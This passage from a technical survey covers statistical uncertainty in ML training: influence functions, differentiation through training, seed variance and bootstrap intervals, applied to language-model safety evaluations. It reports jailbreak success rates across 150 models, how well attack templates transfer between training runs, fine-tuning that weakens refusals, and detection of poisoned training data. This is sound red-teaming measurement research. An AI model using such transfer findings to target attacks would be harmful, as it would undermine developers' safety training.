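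On MNIST, the formula's predictions had these Pearson correlations with the three kinds of refit:

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

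With 20 removals, the correlation between unrelated numbers falls between −0.44 and 0.44 about 95% of the time, so most values in the first two columns are consistent with no relationship. The third column clearly differs from the first two.

Bae and colleagues argue that a local adjustment is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. An error bar for training-data uncertainty needs something different because it describes models trained from the start on other samples of data, which corresponds to the first column.

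*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Roger Grosse and colleagues used influence functions in 2023 to study how language models with 52 billion parameters generalize. Grosse's team approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, a refined version of Kronecker factoring. Repeatedly retraining models of that size is impractical, so it is safest to read the scores as ranking training texts by their effect on a local adjustment to the model.

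### Differentiating through the training run

An analyst can avoid assuming that training reached a minimum by treating the whole run as one long calculation and differentiating it. For gradient descent with step size η, let r_t be the rate at which the weights at step t change as example k loses weight in the loss. Then

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t + ηg_k,

where H_t is the Hessian at step t and g_k is the gradient of example k. The first term carries earlier effects forward, and the second adds the effect of the current step. If training settles at a minimum, r stops changing. The equation then reduces to Hr = g_k, so r = H⁻¹g_k, which is the influence formula.

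Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent without assuming a convex loss or a unique minimum. Their proof assumes that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that the weights stay bounded and approach local minima quickly enough, and that g_k has no component along flat directions. The limit is H⁺g_k, where H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H, plus a movement along the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. If the weights converge to a saddle point instead, r should grow without bound.

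They checked the result on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90%, and movement along the flat directions hardly affected the metric. The proof explains why influence functions can work without convexity, but its assumptions about step sizes and convergence fit language-model training no better than those in the last section.

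*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly, whether or not training has converged. It starts from the gradient of the metric at the final weights and works backward through every update, recording how much the metric depends on each example in that update's batch. The algorithm it relies on, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), has handled models with up to 2 billion parameters. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one backward pass is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

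MAGIC was tested by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and repeating this for many subsets. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in absolute size, whereas those of EK-FAC and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, were not of the right order of magnitude.

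Calculating the influences for one metric takes three to five times as much computing as the training run. Repeating this for thousands of separate test questions would take a lot of computing, but a failure rate is a single metric, so its influences would take far less than a bootstrap with 50 refits. The evaluator still needs the gradient of the failure rate, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

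The high correlations depend on two conditions. First, every retrained model used the same initial weights and data order as the original, so the test excluded seed variance. Second, training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then the method does not measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

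Long training runs cause another problem, because the derivative can grow with each step backward until it overflows. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, and applied MAGIC to blocks of 512 tokens. In an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth at that rate multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, which exceeds the range of standard 32-bit arithmetic, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, no better than chance with 12 subsets each.

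Exact differentiation worked much better over short stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, the median correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 in each of four 100-step windows. In the smaller model, one 400-step window had a correlation of −0.08, but its batches were also smaller, so the window's length may not be the only cause. Exact differentiation therefore looks more promising for a short safety fine-tuning run than for pretraining.

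### Influence across seeds

Ilyas and Engstrom write the expected squared error of a prediction f̂, when the actual result f varies with the seed, as

E(f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − E f)² + Var(f).

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, so even a perfect estimate of an example's average effect can have almost no correlation with the results of single retraining runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrated this on the concrete data by removing one example at a time. The correlation was close to zero when they compared predictions with single runs, but it approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds for each removal, even though the original and retrained models used different seeds. Noisy retraining may therefore explain some of the poor correlations in earlier studies. It can't be the whole explanation, because the formula and a repeated run can differ without any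 randomness, as in the severity example.

Distributional training data attribution is the task of predicting how the whole distribution of results over seeds changes when data is removed. An example can affect the variance without affecting the mean. One experiment removed random tenths of the MNIST data and ranked these removals by their effects. Only 11% of the removals in the top tenth by change in mean were also in the top tenth by change in variance. In tests on small networks, only differentiation through training predicted the changes in variance, while influence functions with an exact or approximate Hessian did not.

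Individual scores can also change between training runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of those images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across several shuffling seeds, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which adds up gradient similarities over training) often selected different examples as influential.

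Panda and colleagues therefore redefine influence as a hypothesis test. They ask how easily someone who sees only a result, such as the loss on a test example, could tell whether the training data included a given set of examples. If the results with and without those examples follow normal distributions with the same spread, this depends only on μ, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. They prove that the comparison approaches this normal case when training consists of many similar steps.

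The f-INE algorithm estimates μ in one run by comparing gradient similarities for batches with and without the examples. It selected examples much more consistently across seeds, and in Llama-3.1-8B it reliably found poisoned training examples that changed the model's opinions.

μ measures an effect relative to seed noise, so it has no units. If μ_i were exact for every training example, Σμ_i² would be the ratio of training-data variance to seed variance. But f-INE's scores can't be used to calculate this ratio, because f-INE works from gradient similarities at single steps, and the theorem that extends these to the whole run gives only an upper limit on μ.

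Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found a similar instability in their arithmetic models. Influence rankings of the same blocks of text had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Patterns across types of data were stable, however. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared 2.1 to 2.6 times as often among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and about as often among the most harmful 5%.

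### From influence scores to a standard error

The infinitesimal jackknife sums squared influences, so its accuracy depends on their scale, which correlation doesn't measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that Kronecker-factored approximations often rank examples well but get the scale wrong by a large factor. They correct this by choosing the constant α for which αH̃⁺Hg is closest to g, on average over training gradients g, where H̃ approximates the Hessian H. This requires no retraining, but it corrects only the Hessian's scale and doesn't account for the difference between a local adjustment and a new training run.

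Suppose the ratings in the severity example have a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the squared influences gives a standard error of 0.14, or 0.10 after subtracting the mean gradient. If the analyst repeated the same early-stopped run on new samples of 100 ratings, the weight would have a standard deviation of only 0.067.

Nilsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in scale when they compared the delta method with the bootstrap on real networks.

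Tests that remove a little data are also easier than estimating an error bar. Removing a random 1% of the examples typically moves a metric by about a tenth of its standard error, while a bootstrap resample moves it by about one standard error. The linear approximation gets worse as the change grows, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's correlations were lower when they removed 20% of the data.

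Seeds complicate the sum of squares further. Write I_i(s) for the influence of example i in a run with seed s, and Ī_i for its average over seeds. The average sum of squares from a single run is

(1/N²) Σ Ī_i² + (1/N²) Σ Var_s(I_i).

The first term approximates the training-data uncertainty in the recipe's average result. The second arises because the same change in data affects different seeds differently. It is already part of seed variance, so adding seed variance to the single-run estimate would count it twice.

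If influences from two seeds had a correlation of 0.09, the first term would be only about 9% of the total, and the single-run standard error would be about 3.3 times too large for the recipe's average. This is only an illustration, because the 0.09 comes from rankings of text blocks in short windows. An analyst with two runs can estimate the first term alone by averaging products instead of squares:

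(1/N²) Σ I_i(s₁) I_i(s₂).

The single-run standard error can be stable even when the rankings are not. The sum of squares depends only on the sizes of the influences, so it could be similar in every run even if different examples were influential each time. The stable patterns across types of data make this plausible for the arithmetic models, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did not test it.

### A test of the standard error

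The experiment proposed earlier, fine-tuning a small model on 50 resamples of its safety data, would also show whether an influence-based standard error is calibrated. Using two seeds per resample, for a total of 100 runs, would separate the two terms above. The metric should be smooth, such as the average probability of a harmful response on a fixed set of prompts, and researchers should measure it precisely enough that evaluation noise is negligible.

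For each seed, researchers should keep the initial weights and batch order fixed and change only how much each example counts. The single-run estimate for that seed should match the standard deviation of its results over the resamples, and the average of products should match the covariance between the two seeds' results over the resamples. With 50 resamples, the measured standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 10%, so the test would detect an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two but not one that is off by 5%.

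Researchers could measure coverage directly by drawing 200 separate training sets from a large pool, training a model on each with the same seed, and computing a 95% interval from each run's influences. About 95% of the intervals should contain the average of the 200 results. If the true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With MAGIC, the test would take about as much compute as 1,000 fine-tuning runs, which is fewer than Choi and colleagues ran.

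## How much safety results differ between training runs

The most accurate predictions in the last section came from tests that kept the seed fixed. When only the seed changes, the measured standard deviation of scores between runs ranges from about 0.03 percentage points for image classifiers on ordinary photographs to more than 3 points for small language models under jailbreak attacks.

### What a new seed changes

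The size of seed variance depends on which random steps researchers repeat. In pretraining, one seed often sets both the initial weights and the data order. Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, starts from the pretrained weights. Its seed may therefore change only the order of the examples, plus the adapters' initial weights if the developer uses LoRA. Even with a fixed seed, runs can differ because of hardware nondeterminism. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the totals differ in their last digits.

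The seed used to sample a finished model's responses is separate from the training seed, and its effect is part of evaluation noise. If an evaluator samples one response per prompt from each of five retrained models, the spread of the five scores includes randomness from both training and sampling.

### Average failure rates of 150 models

Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety results. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 different data sets. For each data set, it includes three 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different seed. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same post-training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. The post-training included safety data, and the architecture and settings never changed.

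Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and every response that the judge did not label a refusal counted as a failure. After correcting for the judge's precision, Chang and colleagues split the variance in average failure rates into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

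The intervals are wide, but the estimates imply that about half of the variation between these models has nothing to do with their data.

Using one model's failure rate to estimate the average for its training recipe gives a standard error of 3.44 percentage points on the judge's uncorrected scale. The Wald standard error for a 53% failure rate on 3,212 prompts is 0.9 points, about a quarter as large.

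The recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so seed noise is about as large as the differences between data sets that a comparison is meant to detect. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order from the six-model averages, versus the 50% expected from random guessing. The error rate against the recipes' true averages is probably a little higher, because each six-model average includes the model being compared.

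With one model per recipe, the 95% interval for the difference between two recipes is plus or minus 9.5 points. Training three base models per recipe, and post-training each once, reduces the standard error of each recipe's average to 1.99 points and the interval to plus or minus 5.5 points.

Repeating only the post-training helps less. If the 3.44 points divide in the same proportions as the variance shares, the pretraining run contributes about 2.7 points and the post-training seed about 2.1. Repeating post-training on one base model could then never bring the standard error below about 2.7 points. Pretraining also takes more compute, at about 745 GPU-hours per new run for Chang and colleagues, compared with about 30 for post-training.

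### Which jailbreaks work

Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts. To measure this, Chang and colleagues correlated the failure rates of every pair of models across the prompts. Twenty responses per prompt leave some sampling noise, which would keep even identical models from correlating perfectly, so they divided each correlation r by a correction factor:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b),

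where ρ_a and ρ_b are the two models' reliabilities, or how well each model's measured failure rates would correlate with a second set of 20 responses per prompt. With reliabilities of 0.94, a measured correlation of 0.925 becomes 0.984.

| Comparison of two models | Same pretraining run | Same data recipe, different run | Different data recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
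| Second model's failure rate on the tenth of prompts that work best on the first, as a share of the first model's rate | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on the first model and also do so on the second | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Attack templates that lead another by 10 to 20 points on the first model but trail it on the second | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

In every row, the new pretraining run accounts for most of the change, and also changing the data adds little. The correlations fall in the same order for all 25 data recipes. Data therefore strongly affects how often a model fails but has little effect on which prompts make it fail.

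Some of the agreement behind the 0.811 correlation is almost guaranteed, because nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply under the strongest attack templates. Chang and colleagues checked this on 1,212 prompts that combine 91 templates with 300 requests. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse. After they subtracted both effects, the gap in correlation between same-run pairs and same-recipe pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

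Red teams looking for the best attack may find a different one on a model from another pretraining run. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on a second model 67% of the time when both came from the same pretraining run, but only 27% of the time when they came from different runs of the same recipe. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, which probably explains some of the disagreement within a run.

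A model's pattern of failures is specific enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and matched it to the most similar of the 75 models with the other post-training seed. In all 75 cases, the two models came from the same pretraining run. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% of matches were correct on average. The same method picked the right data recipe for only 24 of 50 models.

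### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, so the initial weights and data order were the same. If the seed determined the result, the new models would have failed on the same prompts as the original.

In a short test of three runs with that seed, the weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% by step 100. After full training, the distance between each rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

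After post-training, models from different runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average correlation was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Using the same seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two correlations. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect.

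Measured seed variance therefore includes hardware nondeterminism, which was enough to produce most of the difference between these runs. Publishing the seed does not make the jailbreak results reproducible. The evidence comes from a single base model, though, and the small benefit of sharing a seed did not extend to harmless prompts, where same-seed runs agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds.

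### Limits of scale and judge

The largest of these models has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at two smaller sizes. The gap in correlation between same-run and same-recipe pairs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These figures show no clear trend to extrapolate to larger models. The gap hardly changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with examples from other public sources.

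All the models share one architecture and one type of post-training, which does not include reinforcement learning. They fail on more than a quarter of jailbreak prompts, even after correction for the judge's errors. Commercial developers put much more work into safety training, which could make their runs more alike, or could leave fewer weaknesses but make those weaknesses vary more from run to run.

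The audit described earlier showed that the judge flagged many harmless responses. To check whether these errors created the gap, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models. The gap was 0.156 with their labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same responses. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is real for those models, but its size is uncertain.

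Correcting the average failure rates for the judge's precision would reduce the standard error from 3.44 points to about 1.8, but it would reduce the differences between recipes by the same proportion, so the recipes would be no easier to compare.

Pretraining may not always matter more than the later stages. Chang and colleagues note that in earlier work on BERT, a new fine-tuning seed changed the models' task predictions more than a new pretraining seed did.

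### Variation from fine-tuning seeds

Many companies fine-tune a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two ordinary instruction data sets. They used five seeds for each combination and tested every model after each of five passes through the data. Their harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

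The seed changed the harmfulness scores but not the main conclusion, since fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case. After four passes through one data set, the Llama model's scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a 9-point range would imply a standard deviation of about 4 points. This was the largest spread in the experiment, and part of it may come from response sampling, which could give each score a standard error of up to 2 points.

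Fraser and colleagues separated the randomness that comes from sampling from the randomness that comes from training. They tested a single model five times with sampled responses, and the scores varied enough that relying on one test could change a researcher's interpretation. They also tested all five retrained models at temperature zero, where the remaining variation comes from training. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

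Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar problem in a test of accuracy rather than safety. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training methods. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which sets the adapters' initial weights and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a 7.7-point range that was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured.

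The reported sampling error of the 1,000-question test is plus or minus 3.4 points, and the reported training variation is roughly twice as large. That ratio is very uncertain because it comes from only three training runs. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but if scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 28 points.

The low score came mainly from logic questions, where the answer could be true, false or unknown. With one new seed, the share of true statements that a model labeled true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of ability. All three runs reasoned in Greek as intended, so a new seed can greatly change one behavior without affecting another.

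### Variation that disappears on a larger test

Research on image classifiers first suggested that random seeds mattered a lot, and later that they hardly mattered. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a difference large enough to be mistaken for a publishable improvement. However, the standard deviation was only 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation typically span about 1.8 points, so the observed range was about what chance would produce.

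Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked whether lucky random seeds produce better classifiers. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. They happened to suit the images in the first half and would have no real advantage on new ones.

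The explanation is that the networks' errors were almost independent. Whether a network misclassified one image revealed almost nothing about whether it would misclassify another. Let eᵢ be the share of training runs that get image i wrong, and V the variance of the test error between runs. If errors are independent, V equals (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). Any excess over this amount reflects differences that would persist on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan estimates the variance of the true error rate as

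(n/(n − 1)) × ( V − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) ).

On CIFAR-10, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between training runs. Independent errors alone would produce 0.145, which leaves a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points.

For classifiers with two classes, Jordan also derives a formula that estimates the variance between runs from a single run. The variance of the error rate on the test set is about e/(2n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test examples. The formula assumes that the true error rate barely varies between runs, and that images put in a class by, for example, 30% of runs belong to that class 30% of the time. It closely matched the results on 511 small tasks, but jailbreak tests may not meet either condition.

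Jordan found several exceptions. Networks trained for only 4 passes through the data instead of 64 had a standard deviation of 0.52 points in true accuracy. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on a sentence-comparison task was unstable, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Variation also grew when the test images differed from the training images. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, more than seven times that on photographs.

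### Capability scores of ten language models

For the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained from different initial weights, always with the same data order, the standard deviation of scores on capability benchmarks was generally well below the 95% interval for a single model. But half the width of that interval is 1.96 standard errors, so a fairer comparison sets the standard deviation against one standard error:

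| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error for one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

In the last three rows, the standard deviation between seeds is larger than the standard error in the last column. Independent errors cannot produce this, so the seeds seem to produce real differences in those rows, but not necessarily in the first three. MMLU is a special case because these models scored close to chance on it. When Madaan and colleagues had the models choose between the answer texts instead of the letters A to D, the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points.

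### Safety gains much larger than the seed spread

Recent safety-training papers report improvements too large for differences between seeds to plausibly explain. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, and compares this method with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three seeds each and the same 7-billion-parameter starting model. On the WildJailbreak prompts, the average attack success rate was 6.9% with DACE and 19.7% with MAGIC, a difference of 12.8 points. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.70 and 1.55 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 1 point.

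Other differences were too small to distinguish from seed noise. The two methods' scores for answering harmless questions differed by 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.23. Yu and colleagues treat this as a tie. They repeated training with different seeds for only one starting model, and most of their other tables come from single runs.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooking Up Risks*, fine-tuned FoodGuard-4B, a classifier that detects malicious requests about food safety. They trained it on three kinds of jailbreak attack and tested it on those and five others. Across three seeds, its accuracy averaged 99.33% on the familiar attacks (standard deviation 0.31 points) and 99.08% on the new ones (standard deviation 1.25 points). The worst seed scored 97.64% on the new attacks, 29 points above the best existing classifier.

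On one of the new attacks, the three versions detected 90.30%, 99.62% and 100% of malicious requests, a large difference that the averages don't show. The worst version missed 103 of the 1,062 requests, while the best caught them all. A company that trained FoodGuard-4B once could correctly conclude that it beats the alternatives, but could easily misjudge how well its own copy handles that attack.

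### Why the size of the effect varies

Separating item-by-item variation from shifts that affect many items together resolves much of the disagreement between these studies. Item-by-item variation averages out in a large test, as it did for Jordan's classifiers. In the jailbreak study, independent variation across 3,212 prompts could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. If results on all the prompts built from one template rose and fell together while the other 2,000 varied independently, the maximum would be about 2 points. The 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured must therefore partly reflect some checkpoints refusing less than others across many kinds of attack.

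A model's tendency to refuse could plausibly shift in this way. Like the "unknown" answers in the Greek experiment, refusal is a default response that a model can give to many prompts, so a small change in how readily it refuses affects all of them. Image recognition results are less closely linked, because recognizing a cat in one photograph has much less to do with recognizing a truck in another.

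These general differences seem to grow when inputs are unlike the training data. One conjecture is that training pushes every run toward similar behavior on familiar inputs but does little to constrain behavior on unfamiliar ones, so runs can differ more there. This would explain the results for sketches and for the new attacks on FoodGuard-4B. If it is right, jailbreak scores should also vary more between runs than ordinary benchmark scores, because attackers look for prompts that safety training didn't cover. Jordan says the cause of the effect in image classifiers is unknown.

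Low failure rates also make the spread look small in percentage points. At an average rate of 53%, a standard deviation of 3.44 points is a change of about 0.14 in the log-odds of failure. The same change would move a 7% rate by about 0.9 points, close to the 0.70 that Yu and colleagues found. Their models may therefore vary almost as much in log-odds as the models in the jailbreak study, even though they share a pretraining run. With three seeds, this comparison is only approximate.

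The size of an effect determines whether one training run is enough to detect it. If single runs of two methods each had a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the difference between them would have a standard error of 4.9 points. The 12.8-point gain from DACE would be 2.6 standard errors from zero, while a 3-point gain would be 0.6. A list of the prompts that break one checkpoint is less reliable evidence about the training recipe, even from a large test, because another run would produce a somewhat different list.

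## Estimating variation between runs from few training runs

A developer who wants to know how much another training run would change a safety score can repeat all of the training a few times, repeat only the part that takes little compute, or use an estimate from other models. These options require very different amounts of compute, and they don't all estimate the same quantity.

### What a single run leaves unknown

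The checkpoint trained on data D with seed s has failure rate p(D, s). One run gives one value, p(D, s₁), however many prompts the evaluator uses. A rate of 6% could come from a recipe whose runs all have a 6% failure rate or from one whose runs range from 2% to 10%. The usual variance formula divides by the number of runs minus one, so it is undefined for a single run.

Influence functions and the delta method don't fill this gap. They use gradients and second derivatives at one checkpoint, so they estimate how p(D, s₁) varies with the data while the seed stays at s₁. The total variance is

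Var(p) = E_s[ Var_D(p | s) ] + Var_s( E_D[p | s] ).

A calculation at one checkpoint estimates the variance inside the first term for a single seed. It contains no information about the second term.

The earlier severity example shows how much this can leave out. Training started the weight at 0 and moved it two thirds of the way to the average rating. If the starting weight had come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a third of that starting value would remain in the final weight, which would then vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.33. The standard deviation from the training data was 0.067. The loss is the same function wherever training starts, so we can't calculate the 0.33 from its derivatives at the final weight.

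Jordan's formula for two-class classifiers needs only one training run, but it assumes that the true error rate does not differ between runs, and a safety evaluator wants to measure those differences.

### A t interval from a few full runs

With K full runs, the evaluator can compute the average score x̄ and the standard deviation s of the K scores. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the 95% interval for the recipe's average is

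x̄ ± t s/√K,

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. It replaces the usual 1.96 because s is itself a rough estimate. With two runs, s has a 10% chance of being less than an eighth of the true standard deviation, so the multiplier has to be very large.

A prediction interval is a range for the score of the next run. It also has to allow for that run's own variation:

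x̄ ± t s √(1 + 1/K).

A researcher who claims that a training method works needs the first interval, while a company that reruns one recipe on each customer's data needs the second, because each customer gets a single run.

| Runs (K) | t | Half-width for the recipe's average | Half-width for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 s | 15.56 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s | 4.97 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s | 3.04 s |

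As the number of runs grows, the interval for the average shrinks toward zero width, but the prediction interval levels off at about 1.96 times the true standard deviation on each side.

The three Greek-reasoning models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The interval for the recipe's average is 63% to 85%, and the prediction interval for a fourth run is 52% to 96%. These intervals may be misleading because the scores don't look normally distributed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the low score as an occasional failure that lowers roughly one run in three by about 8 points. If that is the true rate, there is a 30% chance that three runs include no failure. Had they trained only the first and third models, the t interval for the average would have been 75.0% to 77.6%, and they would have had no sign that a run could score much lower.

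*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 24 runs, three at each level of supervision. Two runs failed to learn the task, although both had a low training loss and gave confident answers. With one seed per level, performance seemed to stall and then jump as supervision increased, while the three-seed averages rose steadily. The standard deviation between seeds reached 9.4 points at the lower levels of supervision and 4.4 points at the higher ones, but according to the paper, three runs are too few to describe how the variance changes. Evaluators with so few runs should publish every score along with the interval.

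### The cheap bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap needs many refits to measure the spread between them. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, shows that one refit can be enough. The analyst trains on the original data to get an estimate ψ̂, then trains on each of B resamples to get ψ*₁ to ψ*_B, and computes

S² = (1/B) Σ (ψ*_b − ψ̂)².

The 95% interval is ψ̂ ± t_B S, where t_B is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with B degrees of freedom. For B = 1, the interval is ψ̂ ± 12.7 |ψ* − ψ̂|.

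The method works without an accurate standard error. Under the usual conditions for the bootstrap, the original estimate's error, ψ̂ − ψ, is approximately normal with some standard deviation σ. The difference ψ* − ψ̂ is also approximately normal with the same σ, whatever the original data happened to be, so the two are approximately independent. In the ratio

(ψ̂ − ψ) / |ψ* − ψ̂|

the unknown σ cancels. What remains follows a t distribution with one degree of freedom, which lies between −12.7 and 12.7 in 95% of cases.

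Suppose a model has a failure rate of 6.0%, and a refit on one resample has a rate of 6.5%. The interval runs from −0.4% to 12.4%, which is valid but nearly useless. If a second refit has a rate of 5.6%, S is 0.45 points, the multiplier falls to 4.3, and the interval narrows to between 4.1% and 7.9%. Lam and Liu (2023) calculate in *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* that the interval is on average 417% wider with one resample than with an unlimited number, 95% wider with two, 25% wider with five and 11% wider with ten. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from the first five refits.

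In Lam's simulation, which estimated a quantile from 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval covered the true value 92% of the time with one resample and 93% with two. When Lam and Liu tried the method on a linear regression with 9,000 coefficients, coverage was close to 95% with one resample, while two standard bootstrap methods reached only about 80% with ten. They also prove that the coverage error vanishes for certain smooth functions of averages if the number of parameters grows more slowly than the sample. That proof doesn't apply to a language model in safety fine-tuning, which has far more weights than examples.

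Resampling may also affect a neural network in ways the theory doesn't cover. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples and repeats others. If a network has already fitted an example, extra copies may have little effect, so networks retrained on resamples could behave like models trained on less data and differ systematically from the original.

### New seeds in the refits

Retraining usually changes the seed as well as the data. Suppose the data contribute a variance V and the seed a variance W, independently of each other. The original run's error is d + s₀, where d comes from the data and s₀ from the seed. A refit with a new seed differs from the original by

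d* + s₁ − s₀,

where d* comes from the resampling and s₁ from the new seed. The term s₀ now appears in both quantities with opposite signs, so they are no longer independent. The difference also has a variance of V + 2W, while the error it should match has a variance of V + W.

In this simple model, the interval becomes too wide for the recipe's average. With one resample, coverage rises from 95% to 96.3% if V and W are equal, and to 97.5% if all the variation comes from the seed. With many resamples and equal variances, coverage is about 99%. Lam extends the method to problems with both data noise and computational noise by accounting for the dependence. Sampled responses cause the same problem as new seeds, because every test of a model adds fresh noise.

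Reusing the original seed would solve this only if the seed determined the whole run, but it determined very little in the pretraining reruns by Chang and colleagues. An analyst who wants only the seed variance should train twice on the same data, without resampling, and use the t interval for two runs. Its half-width is 6.35 times the difference between the two scores, which makes it half as wide as the cheap bootstrap interval.

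### Removing initialization noise with an auxiliary network

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, try to remove the noise that comes from random initial weights, so that a few refits can measure the data's effect alone. Each fit needs one extra network:

1. Train a network in the usual way from random initial weights.
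2. Find the average output of untrained networks on each training input. This takes no training, and for very wide networks the average is zero.
3. Train an auxiliary network from the same initial weights and on the same inputs, with those averages as its labels.
4. Subtract the average untrained output from the auxiliary network's output. The result estimates how far the first network's prediction is from the average over all initializations.
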